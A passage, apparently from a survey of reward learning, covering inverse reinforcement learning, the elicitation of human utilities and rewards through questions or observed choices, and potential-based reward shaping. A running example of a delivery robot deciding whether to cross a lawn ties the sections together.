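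In the abstract of their 2000 paper, Ng and Russell call these preferences "natural heuristics". The courier's behaviour doesn't show that her margin is large. Someone who only slightly prefers the pavement takes the same route as someone who hates to touch the grass, but maximising the margin always describes the second person. Arora and Doshi say that methods of this kind introduce a bias into the learned reward. The preference for small, sparse rewards is easier to justify, since many tasks do consist of reaching one place or avoiding another, but it is still an assumption about the task. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, Ng and Russell noted that other heuristics might be useful.

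Researchers still use margins to avoid degenerate rewards. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, presents a version in which the expert's action should beat every alternative by at least 1, with a penalty for any shortfall. The zero reward is then penalised in every state, although the margin of 1 is again a convention. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) describes a method that adds samples of worse behaviour and maximises the gap in reward between the expert and these samples. This seems a better basis for choosing a reward than a preference for large margins alone, but somebody has to supply behaviour that really is worse.

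### Large state spaces

A table with one reward for each state is useless for a car whose position and speed can take infinitely many values. For such tasks, Ng and Russell's second algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are functions that the designer chooses in advance:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

A feature φᵢ might be the car's speed or its distance from the kerb. The algorithm has to find only the d weights, however many states there are. If Vᵢ is the value of the expert's policy when φᵢ alone is the reward, then the expected return is V = α₁V₁ + … + α_dV_d. This is also linear in the weights, so the optimality condition still consists of linear inequalities.

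There are now infinitely many inequalities, one for each state and alternative action, so the algorithm applies them only at a sample of states. The designer's chosen features may also be unable to express the expert's real reward, in which case there may be no useful set of weights that satisfies every inequality. The algorithm therefore allows violations but penalises them by counting a negative margin double. It also keeps every weight between −1 and 1. Unlike the first algorithm, it may return a reward for which the expert's policy is not quite optimal.

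### Recorded behaviour

In practice an observer rarely has the expert's complete policy, only recordings of what the expert did on particular occasions. The third algorithm works from such recordings and compares the expert with a growing list of other policies. According to The Gradient, it starts with a random policy and estimates that policy's return, and the expert's, by averaging over many trips. A linear program then finds the feature weights that put the expert furthest ahead, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method finds the best policy for those weights. The algorithm adds that policy to the list and repeats the procedure.

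The delivery task shows why the repetition matters. Suppose the reward is u for each step plus v for crossing the lawn, with both weights between −1 and 1 and no discounting. A trip ends at the door or after 8 steps. The expert takes the long route, which has 5 steps and avoids the lawn, so her return is 5u.

Suppose the first random policy takes the short route, which has a return of 3u + v. The expert's lead is then 2u − v, which is largest when u = 1 and v = −1. These values reward the robot for walking, so the best policy is to walk along the pavement for all 8 steps without delivering anything, for a return of 8u.

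Once wandering is on the list, the algorithm also counts the expert's lead over it, which is 5u − 8u = −3u. Negative leads count double, so the old weights now score 3 − 6 = −3. The best weights are now u = −½ and v = −1, which give the expert a lead of 0 over the short route and 1.5 over wandering. After two rounds, the algorithm therefore penalizes steps. Under these weights, crossing the lawn is penalized as much as two steps, and the expert's route is optimal but tied with the short one. A further round might change the weights again.

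Each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, and the weights may not settle until the list is long. Parr considers the algorithm not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

### The experiments of 2000

Ng and Russell tried the three algorithms on small simulated tasks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5's public reimplementation of their paper, gives most of the settings.

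The first task was a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for the upper right, where the task ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but with probability 0.3 it moves in a random direction instead. Only one square has a reward. The algorithm received the optimal policy and the transition probabilities and had to recover the reward. Shaz-5 closely approximated the true reward with the same method. Plots from the original paper, reproduced in The Gradient, show that the estimate becomes simpler as λ increases. The test suits the heuristic well because an L1 penalty favours a reward in a single square.

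Zhu and colleagues repeated the exercise on a 16-by-16 grid with a 10% chance of a random move. With λ set to 2 and Rmax to 100, the program took 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between the recovered reward and the true one was 0.85, where 1 means the two are proportional and a random reward would score about 0. The best actions under the two rewards matched in 94% of the squares. The constraints guarantee that the expert's policy is optimal for the recovered reward, so the remaining 6% are presumably ties, where the expert's action is one of several equally good ones.

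The second task was the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must get out of a valley by rocking back and forth. The state is the car's position and velocity. The true reward is −1 for each step until the car reaches the top, without discounting. Ng and Russell used 26 features, each a bell-shaped function centred on a different position. *IRL Experiment on Mountain Car*, a page of notes on another reimplementation, adds that they modelled the dynamics on a grid of 120 positions by 120 velocities and imposed the inequalities at about 5,000 states. According to Shaz-5, the resulting reward captured the structure of the true one. The features helped the algorithm somewhat because they depend only on position, as does the true reward, which changes only at the top of the hill.

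For the third algorithm, they used a continuous version of the first grid. The agent moves in a square with sides of length 1, covering 0.2 in its chosen direction at each step, plus some noise. The true reward is 1 in the corner where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. The agent can stay in that corner and keep collecting the reward. Using two-dimensional bell-shaped features and only sampled trajectories as evidence, the algorithm found what Shaz-5 calls "reasonable solutions".

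Learned rewards are hard to score because two rewards can look very different and produce the same behaviour, or differ in only a few states and produce quite different behaviour. Arora and Doshi recommend finding the best policy for the learned reward and measuring how much less true return it gets than the expert's policy. This requires knowing the true reward, which is possible only in a test.

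Ng and Russell's tests show that the linear programs work when their assumptions hold. In the grid test, for example, the expert was an optimal policy for a reward that Ng and Russell had written themselves, so they could be sure the policy made no mistakes and could compare the recovered reward with the original. Researchers can't do either when the expert is a human driver or a bee.

### What the courier's route reveals

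In the delivery task, suppose the observer knows every reward except the lawn penalty c and watches an expert courier take the long route. If the courier does not discount later rewards, the observer can conclude only that c is at least 2. If the courier discounts them at γ = 0.9, c must be at least about 2.92, so the observer needs to know the courier's discount factor to find the bound.

The margin heuristic gives a definite but untrustworthy answer. At the depot, the long route is better by c − 2. The program raises c to the largest value the designer allows if the penalty weight λ is below 1, and lowers it to 2, the smallest value that fits, if λ is above 1.

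This limits the advantage of a reward over a copied policy. When roadworks lengthen the pavement route to 8 steps, going round has a return of 2 and crossing the lawn still has a return of 7 − c, so the robot should go round only if c is at least 5. The courier's old route fits both c = 3 and c = 6, but the robot should now cross the lawn if c = 3 and go round if c = 6.

If the observer knows none of the rewards beforehand, she learns even less. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with the courier taking the long route. If the courier must choose between the two routes, a reward of 1 for each step and another 1 for crossing the lawn is also consistent with that choice, because the long route earns 5 and the route across the lawn earns 3 + 1 = 4. A courier who likes the grass may therefore still take the long route because she enjoys walking.

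Ng and Russell's formulation takes the behaviour, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and any features as inputs, and outputs a reward. It assumes that the behaviour is optimal, so a courier who goes round the lawn only because she has never noticed the short cut counts as evidence that c is at least 2. The assumption also does not allow for inconsistent behaviour. If the courier goes round the lawn on four days out of five and crosses it on the fifth, both routes can be optimal only if c is exactly 2. Researchers began to address inconsistency a few years later with models of noisy and suboptimal experts.

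## Asking people for their utilities, 2000 to 2011

A courier's route gives at best a lower bound on the lawn penalty c. The lawn's owner probably couldn't supply the value if asked, because few people can say how many steps of delay an untrodden lawn is worth. Decision analysts, who help people with difficult choices, have long known that people give poor answers when asked directly for such numbers.

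### The standard gamble

Analysts ask people to make choices and infer their utilities from the answers. The usual question is the standard gamble, which comes from the utility theory that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The respondent chooses between some outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. If p is close to 1 she takes the gamble, and if it is close to 0 she refuses it. At some p in between she is indifferent, and that p is the utility of the certain outcome on a scale where the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1.

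Suppose the best outcome for the lawn's owner is a delivery in 3 steps, with a return of 7, and the worst is a delivery in 13 steps, with a return of −3. Both leave the grass untouched. Crossing the lawn has a return of 7 − c, which is 1 − c/10 on the scale from 0 to 1. If she is indifferent between the crossing and the gamble at p = 0.7, then c is 3. To find out only whether c exceeds 2, the analyst can ask whether she prefers the gamble at p = 0.8 to the crossing.

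Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, describe a typical medical version. A patient imagines a condition that limits her activities, and a pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise kills her painlessly. The interviewer asks whether she would take the pill, varying p until her answer changes. Most interviewers lower p a little at a time, though some alternate between high and low values. The sequence affects the resulting utility, which would not happen if people were simply reporting one they already had. Every such interview also has to end near the point of indifference, where answers are least reliable.

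A full interview needs a series of these questions for every outcome. Chajewska and her co-authors studied the decision of whether a pregnant woman should have a test for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. Each outcome combined the type of test, the condition of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy, what the woman knew about the fetus, and whether she had a successful pregnancy later, which makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 outcomes. Respondents tire long before the end of such a list. Many give inconsistent answers even after training, and different methods of questioning produce very different utilities for the same person.

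Clinicians had often avoided the problem by using one utility function for everybody, which led them to advise all women over 35 to have the test. According to Chajewska and colleagues, this advice rarely suits a whole group of patients, because the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about miscarriage and having a child with Down's syndrome.

The standard gamble also assumes that people weigh probabilities as expected utility theory prescribes. Psychologists have often found that they don't, and shorter interviews do not fix this problem. Suppose the lawn's owner treats a probability of 0.8 as if it were 0.7. If the true value of c is 2.5, she prefers the robot on the lawn to the gamble, so the analyst wrongly concludes that c is below 2.

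### Utility as a random variable

Chajewska and colleagues treated a person's utility function as a random variable instead of trying to find it exactly. They estimated its prior distribution from people who had already completed full interviews. Their program asked a new person only the questions likely to improve its recommendation.

The paper is about influence diagrams, not reinforcement learning. An influence diagram is a graph of the decisions someone must make, the chance events that affect the result, and what the person will know at each point. In the prenatal model, the woman chooses one of two tests or neither, then decides whether to end the pregnancy. All the probabilities are given, and no agent learns by trial and error. The robot's choice between two known routes is the same kind of decision, so it can serve as a small example.

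Suppose the designer has seen enough lawn owners to believe that c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 6. The program first finds the best strategy under this belief. This is easy because expected return is linear in the rewards, so a route's average return over all possible values of c equals its return at the average c, which is 3. Crossing the lawn then returns 4 and going round returns 5, so without further information the robot should go round.

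The program next considers what it could ask. The value of information of a question is the expected return after hearing the answer and acting on it, minus the expected return of acting now:

value = P(no) × (best return after "no") + P(yes) × (best return after "yes") − (best return now)

Suppose the robot asks whether c exceeds 2. With probability 1/3 the answer is no, in which case c averages 1 and the robot crosses the lawn for an expected return of 6. If the answer is yes, the robot goes round for 5, as it would have done without asking. The question is therefore worth (1/3) × 6 + (2/3) × 5 − 5 = 1/3. Asking whether c exceeds 1 is worth only 1/4, because a no would be very informative but is unlikely. Asking whether c exceeds 3 is also worth 1/4. Asking whether c exceeds 4 is worth nothing, because c averages 2 if the answer is no and the routes tie, so neither answer gives the robot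 a reason to change its plan.

The program asks the question with the highest value and updates the distribution. After a yes to the question about 2, c is uniform between 2 and 6. The program then estimates the expected loss, which is how much worse the current recommendation is, on average, than the best strategy for the person's true utilities. To do this, it draws many utility functions from the current distribution, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how far the current recommendation falls short of it. The program stops asking questions when this average falls below a threshold set in advance.

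The robot's expected loss is 1/3 before any question and zero after the yes-or-no question about 2, whichever answer the owner gives. Learning c exactly would not reduce the loss any further.

### Why the best questions lie at ties

Chajewska and colleagues proved that the best threshold, which they call a split point, always lies where two strategies have the same expected utility. The program therefore only has to compare questions at those points, even though a threshold can be any number.

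To see why, suppose the program asks whether c exceeds 3. The robot goes round the lawn if the owner says yes and crosses it if the owner says no. If c is between 2 and 3, the owner says no and the robot crosses, although going round would be better. Moving the split point down to 2 makes the robot go round in these cases without changing its behaviour in any others.

The general proof uses the same step. As one utility varies, with the others held at their averages, the expected utility of each strategy is a straight line. For any split point, the program can compare the best strategy after each answer and move the split point to where their two lines cross. Every value between the old and new split points then gets the better of the two strategies. A third strategy may now be best after one of the answers, but switching to it can only raise the expected utility further.

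If k strategies are each best for some value of the utility, the program has to check at most 2k − 1 split points. The number k cannot exceed the number of nodes in the tree of decisions and chance events, even though the total number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of that tree.

This version of the argument treats the utilities of different outcomes as independent, but they often aren't. A woman who dreads one outcome that involves a miscarriage probably dreads the others too. Chajewska and colleagues therefore also allowed the prior to be a multivariate normal distribution. Learning one utility then shifts the averages of the others linearly, so the proof still works. An answer cuts off part of the distribution, which is then no longer normal. The program fits a new normal distribution to choose the next question, but uses the exact distribution to decide when to stop.

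### The prenatal study

They tested the program on 51 utility functions that an earlier study had elicited from pregnant women considering prenatal diagnosis. They used five-fold cross-validation, which meant dividing the women into five groups, estimating the prior from four groups and testing on the fifth, until each group had been tested once. They repeated the test for each possible age of the mother, because age changes the probability of an abnormality.

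With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the program asked between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on age. With the stricter one it asked between 5.9 and 9.0. The longest interview had 16 questions. The average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 under the looser threshold and between 0.001 and 0.015 under the stricter one, on a scale where the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0. Some recommendations were much worse than average, with losses as high as 0.28 under the looser threshold and 0.087 under the stricter one. An earlier method based on classification, from *Utility elicitation as a classification problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998), needed many more questions to reach a loss comparable to that of the looser threshold.

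The questions were also fairly easy. The probability in the first question was, on average, 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference, compared with 0.21 in the second and 0.13 in the third. A method that looks for ties between strategies need not end up at the respondent's own point of indifference. When it does, she has little preference between the two strategies, so a wrong answer does her little harm. For example, an owner with c = 2.1 who mistakenly denies that c exceeds 2 loses only 0.1.

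The study is good evidence that a decision with 108 outcomes may depend on only a few numbers. It is weaker evidence about interviews, because it used recorded utilities instead of live respondents, who might have misunderstood a question or changed their minds. The prior was also crude, because the database included so few women that Chajewska and colleagues had to treat all utilities as independent and assume that they do not change with age. The short interviews also depended on 51 long ones that someone else had already conducted.

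### Decisions in place of answers

A prior can be updated using behaviour as well as answers. In *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001) inferred utilities from decisions a person had already made. Suppose the observer again starts with c uniform between 0 and 6, and sees the owner carry a parcel round the lawn herself. If she chose the better route, c must be at least 2. The observer now believes that c is uniform between 2 and 6, just as if the owner had answered yes to the best question.

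This approach gives a distribution over c, with an average of 4, while Ng and Russell's linear program returns a single value. The result still depends on what the designer assumes. An observer who started with c uniform between 0 and 20 would arrive at an average of 11 after seeing the same walk. The prior from 51 women was at least based on data from similar people.

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, class the 2001 paper as a Bayesian extension of inverse reinforcement learning, a line that others later developed for Markov decision processes. They criticise it as passive because the observer takes whatever behaviour happens to occur. They also object to direct questions, which can be hard to answer and which some people, such as a shop's customers, have no obligation to answer.

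Their own method changes the person's incentives and observes what she does. Suppose a courier always goes round the lawn, and her employer offers a bonus of 1.5 for crossing it. If she still goes round, c must be at least 3.5. In general, the program picks a reward that fits all the behaviour observed so far and offers an incentive that would change the behaviour of someone with that reward. If the person doesn't behave as predicted, the chosen reward was wrong, and her new behaviour adds further inequalities of the kind Ng and Russell derived. In simulations with up to 20 states and 5 actions, the program needed very few rounds.

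The method assumes that the person does not think ahead about future incentives. A courier who realised that refusing a bonus leads to a larger one might hold out for more, and the employer would then overestimate c.

### Questions that are useful only together

The program of 2000 values each question as if it were the last. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example where this fails badly. Each of six risky decisions leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and one safe decision leads to a seventh outcome with a utility of about 0.75. The user likes exactly one pair of neighbouring outcomes, with utilities of about 0.95, and cares little for the other four, with utilities of about 0.05. Each of the six pairs is equally likely to be the one the user likes.

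Suppose the program asks about one of the risky outcomes and finds that the user likes it. Two pairs remain possible. The decision that leads to one of them has an expected utility of 0.95 if that pair is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, or 0.725 on average. That is below the safe decision's 0.75, so no single answer can change the recommendation. Each question therefore has zero value on its own, and the program recommends the safe decision without asking anything. Yet a second question would identify the right pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95.

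Boutilier addressed this by treating the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, a sequential decision problem in which the agent cannot see the state and has to infer it from evidence. The state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The agent can ask a question, which carries a penalty, or make a final decision, which ends the interview and earns the user's expected utility for that decision. Under the Bellman equation, a question's value includes the benefit of any later questions that it makes worthwhile.

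The formulation also allows for wrong answers. In several of his examples, Boutilier assumed that a user answers incorrectly 3% of the time. For the lawn, this error rate lowers the value of asking whether c exceeds 2 from 0.33 to about 0.28, mainly because the robot now occasionally crosses a lawn whose owner minds a great deal. In *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, Perrault and Boutilier later replaced this fixed rate with one that depends on the situation, because people answer more accurately about conditions they are in or have recently experienced, such as the temperature of the room they are sitting in.

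Boutilier could not solve the problem exactly because both the utilities and the possible questions are continuous, so he approximated the value function. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main part of the computation took about 3.3 hours before the interview, and the program could then choose each question in a fraction of a second. But he reports that it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the approximation was loose. The example shows convincingly that valuing one question at a time can fail, but it is less clear that users would have been better off with his program, at least in its first version.

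### Doing without a prior

A designer may have no database of earlier respondents, or may want a guarantee that does not depend on one. Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003) replaced the prior with a set of utilities that are still possible. The regret of a decision is how far it falls short of the best decision for the user's true utilities. Since these are unknown, the program computes the largest regret each decision could have and recommends the one with the smallest maximum.

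If c can be anything between 0 and 6, crossing the lawn has a maximum regret of 4, at c = 6, and going round has a maximum regret of 2, at c = 0. The robot should therefore go round, and the designer can promise the owner that no other route would have been better by more than 2.

An even more cautious rule, called maximin, picks the decision with the best worst-case return. For example, maximin and minimax regret disagree when c lies between 0 and 2.5. Maximin picks going round, which always has a return of 5, because crossing might have a return of only 4.5. Minimax regret picks crossing, because crossing can be worse than going round by at most 0.5, while going round can be worse than crossing by 2. Crossing seems more sensible to anyone who does not think that the lawn's owner is hostile.

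Answers to standard gambles shrink the set of possible utilities, and the program has to choose questions that reduce the maximum regret quickly. Wang and Boutilier compared several rules for choosing them. One picks the question whose less helpful answer reduces regret the most. This matches the method's focus on the worst case, but it often stalls, because every available question may have an answer that brings no immediate improvement. Another rule averages the improvement over the two answers, and it can get stuck on a question to which only one answer is possible. The rule that worked best weights each answer by its probability, assuming that all remaining utilities are equally likely. Because this assumption affects only the choice of questions, the guarantee still holds if it is false, though the interview may take longer.

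They tested the rules on a simulated bidder in three simultaneous auctions, with 27 possible combinations of bids and 8 possible sets of goods to win. They generated the answers from 40 random utility functions. With the probability-weighted rule, the average guaranteed regret fell below 0.1 within 20 questions, and the actual regret came close to zero. The simple-average rule left a guaranteed regret of 0.18 after 40 questions, worse than asking questions at random. The worst-case rule stopped improving after at most five questions, with a guaranteed regret of 0.8 and an actual regret of 0.3.

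Prior knowledge still helped in a test on flights from Toronto to San Francisco. The simulated travellers had similar tastes, and the program used a rough description of those tastes to choose its questions. It found the best flight within four questions every time. So a designer can use what she knows about other people to shorten the interview, and the guarantee doesn't depend on that knowledge.

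### Rewards in Markov decision processes

All of these methods concern the utilities of outcomes. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) applied the regret approach to the reward function of a Markov decision process. Regan and Boutilier call the idea that an agent can observe its reward "a convenient fiction", except in settings with simple, measurable goals. Transition probabilities can be learned from data and vary little between users, but rewards depend on the user.

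Rewards are harder to ask about than ordinary utilities because there may be one for every action in every state, and because people tend to confuse the reward of a state with its value. The owner may call the garden gate a good place for the robot to be only because it leads to the door. Regan and Boutilier acknowledged this problem but did not solve it.

They describe a policy by a list f of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If r is the list of rewards, the policy's expected return is r · f, the sum of each reward times its number of visits. The minimax regret over the set of rewards that are still possible is

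min over f, max over r, max over g of (r · g − r · f)

This describes a game against an imaginary adversary. The designer picks a policy f, and the adversary then picks the rewards r and a rival policy g that make f look as bad as possible. Always going round gave the robot a maximum regret of 2, but f may also be a policy that chooses at random. If the robot crosses the lawn with probability 1/3, its maximum expected regret falls to 4/3, which occurs at both c = 0 and c = 6.

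Ordinary dynamic programming does not work here because it would let the adversary choose different rewards at different times. Regan and Boutilier's program starts with a short list of the adversary's options and finds the best policy against them. It then searches for the option that is worst for this policy, adds it to the list, and repeats until no option is worse for the policy than those already listed. The search is slow, and exact solutions are practical only for small tasks, but a faster approximation gave average errors well under 10%.

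Each question asks whether the reward for some action in some state is at least b, which an interviewer can rephrase as a standard gamble. Since b is the midpoint of the range that is still possible, either answer halves the range. Two rules for deciding which reward to ask about were taken from *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006), which introduced them for choosing among product configurations. One picks the reward with the widest range. The other, called the current solution rule, first multiplies each range by how often the current policy or the adversary's rival policy visits that state.

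Suppose the robot's map includes a yard behind the depot, where the penalty for each step could be anything from 1 to 11. Under the widest-range rule, the first question is about the yard. No sensible route goes there, so the current solution rule skips it and starts with whether c is at least 3. If the answer is yes, no more questions are needed. If it is no, c is between 0 and 3, so the next question is whether c is at least 1.5. The method of 2000 would have needed only one question, whether c is at least 2, but it requires computing where strategies tie, which is much harder when there are thousands of policies.

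Regan and Boutilier tried both rules on 20 random tasks, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With the current solution rule, the guaranteed regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. Policies were close to optimal after fewer than 50, but proving this took the remaining questions. By the end, the ranges of possible rewards still had 67.8% of their original total length. The widest-range rule cut them to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly, because much of the information it gathered about the reward made no difference to the choice of policy.

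They also simulated a data centre that divides computing resources between two servers as demand changes. The task has 90 states and 10 actions, or 900 state-action combinations. After 200 questions, both the guaranteed and the actual regret were close to zero, and the program had asked about 12% of the combinations. A comparable procedure based on maximin asked about 68%.

These savings are impressive, but 100 questions is still a lot for a task with ten states, and a patient who tires of standard gambles would not answer 200. The number matters less in the data centre, where the answers come from simulations run on the servers. The experiments also assumed that every answer is correct. If the owner's c is 3.2 and she wrongly says that it is below 3, the program permanently rules out the true value, and its guarantee no longer applies to her.

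*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) speeds up the calculation of regret by keeping a list of policies that are each best for at least one possible reward. As answers come in, the program drops policies that can no longer be best to make room for others. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) reduces the number of unknowns by assuming that the reward is a sum of separate parts, such as one for delay and one for damage to the lawn. Regan and Boutilier test this approach on data centres and assistive technology.

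Other researchers asked different kinds of questions. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (2013), Weng and Zanuttini asked a tutor to compare whole sequences of rewards, so nobody had to put a number on a single step. Comparisons later became the usual way to train neural networks on human judgements. In *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh had the agent ask which features of its surroundings it may change. A robot, for example, would ask whether it may walk on the grass.

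### What is fixed and what is asked

All the methods that rely on questions require the decision problem to be known before the interview starts. The program uses the map, the transition probabilities and the discount factor to work out which answers would change the best policy. A Q-learning robot that has not explored the lawn cannot compute whether c matters. The designer must also supply a prior or a range for each reward, and must trust the answers or at least know how often they are wrong.

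Only the reward is unknown, and the program learns only as much about it as the decision requires. This keeps the interview short, but the answers may not be enough for a different decision. Once the owner has said that c exceeds 2, the robot can choose the better of its two routes without asking anything else. If roadworks then lengthen the pavement route from 5 steps to 8, going round has a return of 2. With c uniform between 2 and 6, crossing the lawn has an expected return of 3, so the robot should cross unless it can ask another question. The best question is now whether c exceeds 5, and asking it raises the expected return by 1/8.

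## Tests and extensions of reward shaping since 2003

Unlike preference elicitation, reward shaping takes the objective reward as given. After 1999, researchers studied how a potential affects an agent that is still learning. The theorem of Ng and colleagues does not establish how quickly such an agent will find an optimal policy, or whether it will find one.

### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora compared two Q-learning agents that have exactly the same experiences. One receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and starts with the estimates Q₀(s, a). The other receives no shaping reward, but its estimates start at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Q-learning changes an estimate by the learning rate times an error, which for the shaped agent is

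r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Call the other agent's estimates Q⁺. Its error is

r + γ maxₐ′ Q⁺(s′, a′) − Q⁺(s, a)

At the start, Q⁺ equals Q + Φ. Substituting Q + Φ for Q⁺ in the second formula gives the first, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′ and can be taken out of the maximum. Both agents therefore make the same correction, so Q⁺ still equals Q + Φ and the argument applies again to the next step.

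In the delivery robot example, suppose γ is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the potential is minus the fewest steps to the door. The robot's first step onto the pavement has a reward of −1 and lowers the potential from −3 to −4, so shaping adds −1. The shaped robot's estimate starts at 0, and an error of −2 changes it to −0.2. The unshaped robot's estimate starts at −3 and its estimate for the next square is −4, so the error is −1 − 4 + 3 = −2 and the estimate becomes −3.2. The two estimates still differ by −3, the potential of the depot.

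The two agents also behave alike if their rule for choosing actions depends only on the differences between the action values in a state. Such rules include always taking the best action, taking it most of the time with occasional random moves, and Boltzmann choice, which picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. A rule that picked actions in proportion to the values themselves would not depend only on the differences. With values of 1 and 3, it would choose the better action 75% of the time, and adding 10 to both would reduce that to 54%.

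A potential therefore represents prior knowledge about how promising each state is. It doesn't change the agent's goal, and experience gradually overrides it where it is wrong. At a learning rate of 0.1, the direct weight of an initial estimate in a Q-value falls to about 1% after 44 updates. Sutton and Barto advise leaving the reward unchanged and giving the agent an initial guess at the value function, which in this setting is equivalent to potential-based shaping. Wiewiora recommends the initial guess whenever the agent keeps a table of values, because it is simpler. Shaping may still be useful in continuous tasks, where there is no table to initialize.

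The equivalence also shows how a potential can do harm. Earlier work on starting values had found that an agent whose estimates start too low may need time exponential in the size of the task to reach the goal even once, whereas the time is only polynomial if the estimates start too high and the task has no randomness. An agent with estimates that are too high finds every action it tries worse than estimated, so it switches to an untried one. If the estimates are too low, the first action that beats its estimate then looks best, and the agent may keep repeating it. In the grid experiment of 1999, every step had a reward of −1. Assuming the agent's own estimates started at zero, as is usual, the three conditions corresponded to starting values of zero, half the estimated true value and the full estimate. None of these was much too low, so the experiment did not test whether a potential that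 makes the starting values too low slows learning.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may learn something about the task halfway through training, or may let a program improve the potential as the agent's own estimates improve. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to such cases in 2012. If Φₖ is the potential in force at step k, the shaping reward is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

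The agent loses the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on arriving there, so the terms cancel as they do for a fixed potential. Suppose γ = 1 and the designer raises the potential of the garden gate from 2 to 5 while the robot is standing there. A program that adds 2 on arrival but subtracts 5 on departure gives the robot a net penalty of 3 for using the gate, which may lead it to take a worse route.

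Under the conditions Bahrpeyma sets out, the transition probabilities and the objective reward must stay fixed, and γ must be below 1. The potentials must stay within fixed bounds in a task that never ends, and in a task that ends, the final potential must not depend on the last action. The value of each potential must also be available when the program uses it.

That last condition is easy to break when a program stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on them again later, as many programs that learn with neural networks do. If the program updates the arrival half of a stored shaping reward but not the departure half, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both halves with the current potential restores the form used in the 1999 theorem, but the learner then faces a new shaped task each time the potential changes. These tasks all have the same optimal policies, but no theorem in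 Bahrpeyma's review shows that a network trained on one task after another will settle on an optimal policy.

The guarantee also depends on what makes the potential change. If the potential changes on a fixed schedule, shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original task. If it depends on the agent's own value estimates, the theorem applies only to a much larger process whose states include the contents of the agent's memory, and Bahrpeyma warns against reading this as a guarantee about the original task. This restriction is inconvenient because the agent's improving estimates are the most obvious source of a better potential.

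### Endings, actions and histories

The rule that potentials must be zero where a task ends comes from Grześ (2017), who showed that breaking it can change the policy an agent converges to. A designer who writes the potential by hand can set those values to zero, but a neural network that learns a potential will not necessarily output zero there, so the programmer has to enforce the rule.

Some advice concerns actions instead of states, such as "prefer the pavement at the depot". In 2003, Wiewiora and others let the potential depend on the action as well. The subtraction in the original proof still works, but the agent now learns Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the amount subtracted differs between actions. Suppose c = 3, so the long route is worth 5 and the short one 4. If the designer gives the long route a potential of 2 and the short one 0, the robot learns values of 3 and 4 and would take the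 short route across the lawn. To act correctly, it has to add the potentials back before comparing the actions.

Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, depend on what the agent has already seen and can change the optimal policy. In 2024, Forbes and colleagues proposed that the program give the bonus and then deduct it before the episode ends. It must deduct the full amount, and never before giving the bonus. With discounting, the deduction has to grow with the delay. At γ = 0.9, cancelling a bonus of 1 ten steps later requires a deduction of about 2.87.

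A year later, they published a method that uses the agent's own value estimates to correct the bonus, so that an action that is worse under the objective reward never looks best. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, this method kept the benefit of the curiosity bonus, while earlier corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus. Lidayan and colleagues (2025) instead define the potential over the agent's whole history. If that potential is bounded and only rises, its remaining increases eventually become too small to matter, and the agent's policy gets arbitrarily close to optimal.

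All these constructions keep the objective reward and add to it. Bahrpeyma separates them from methods that replace the objective reward with a learned or generated one, where the invariance theorems do not directly apply.

### Whether shaping helps

There is much less theory about whether shaping speeds up learning than about whether it is safe. Laud and DeJong (2003) defined the reward horizon as the number of decisions between an action and a reward that reveals whether the action was good. On the delivery robot's long route, the first step has a horizon of five without shaping. With V* as the potential, the horizon is one, because a wrong turn lowers the reward immediately. Laud and DeJong showed that when the horizon is short, learning time is polynomial in the size of a critical region of the task and need not grow with the size of the whole task. Gupta and colleagues (2022) added shaped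 rewards to a method that explores by seeking novelty, and proved that some shaped rewards reduce the number of steps an agent needs to learn. Both results concern well-chosen rewards, so they do not show that a typical potential will help.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared potentials with ordinary bonuses on a simulated humanoid. Potentials sped up learning only marginally more, but they were much less sensitive to scaling. This made them easier to tune, which could matter more than speed to an engineer who spends weeks adjusting weights. The lower sensitivity fits the theorem, since doubling a potential doesn't change the optimal policies, while doubling an ordinary bonus may.

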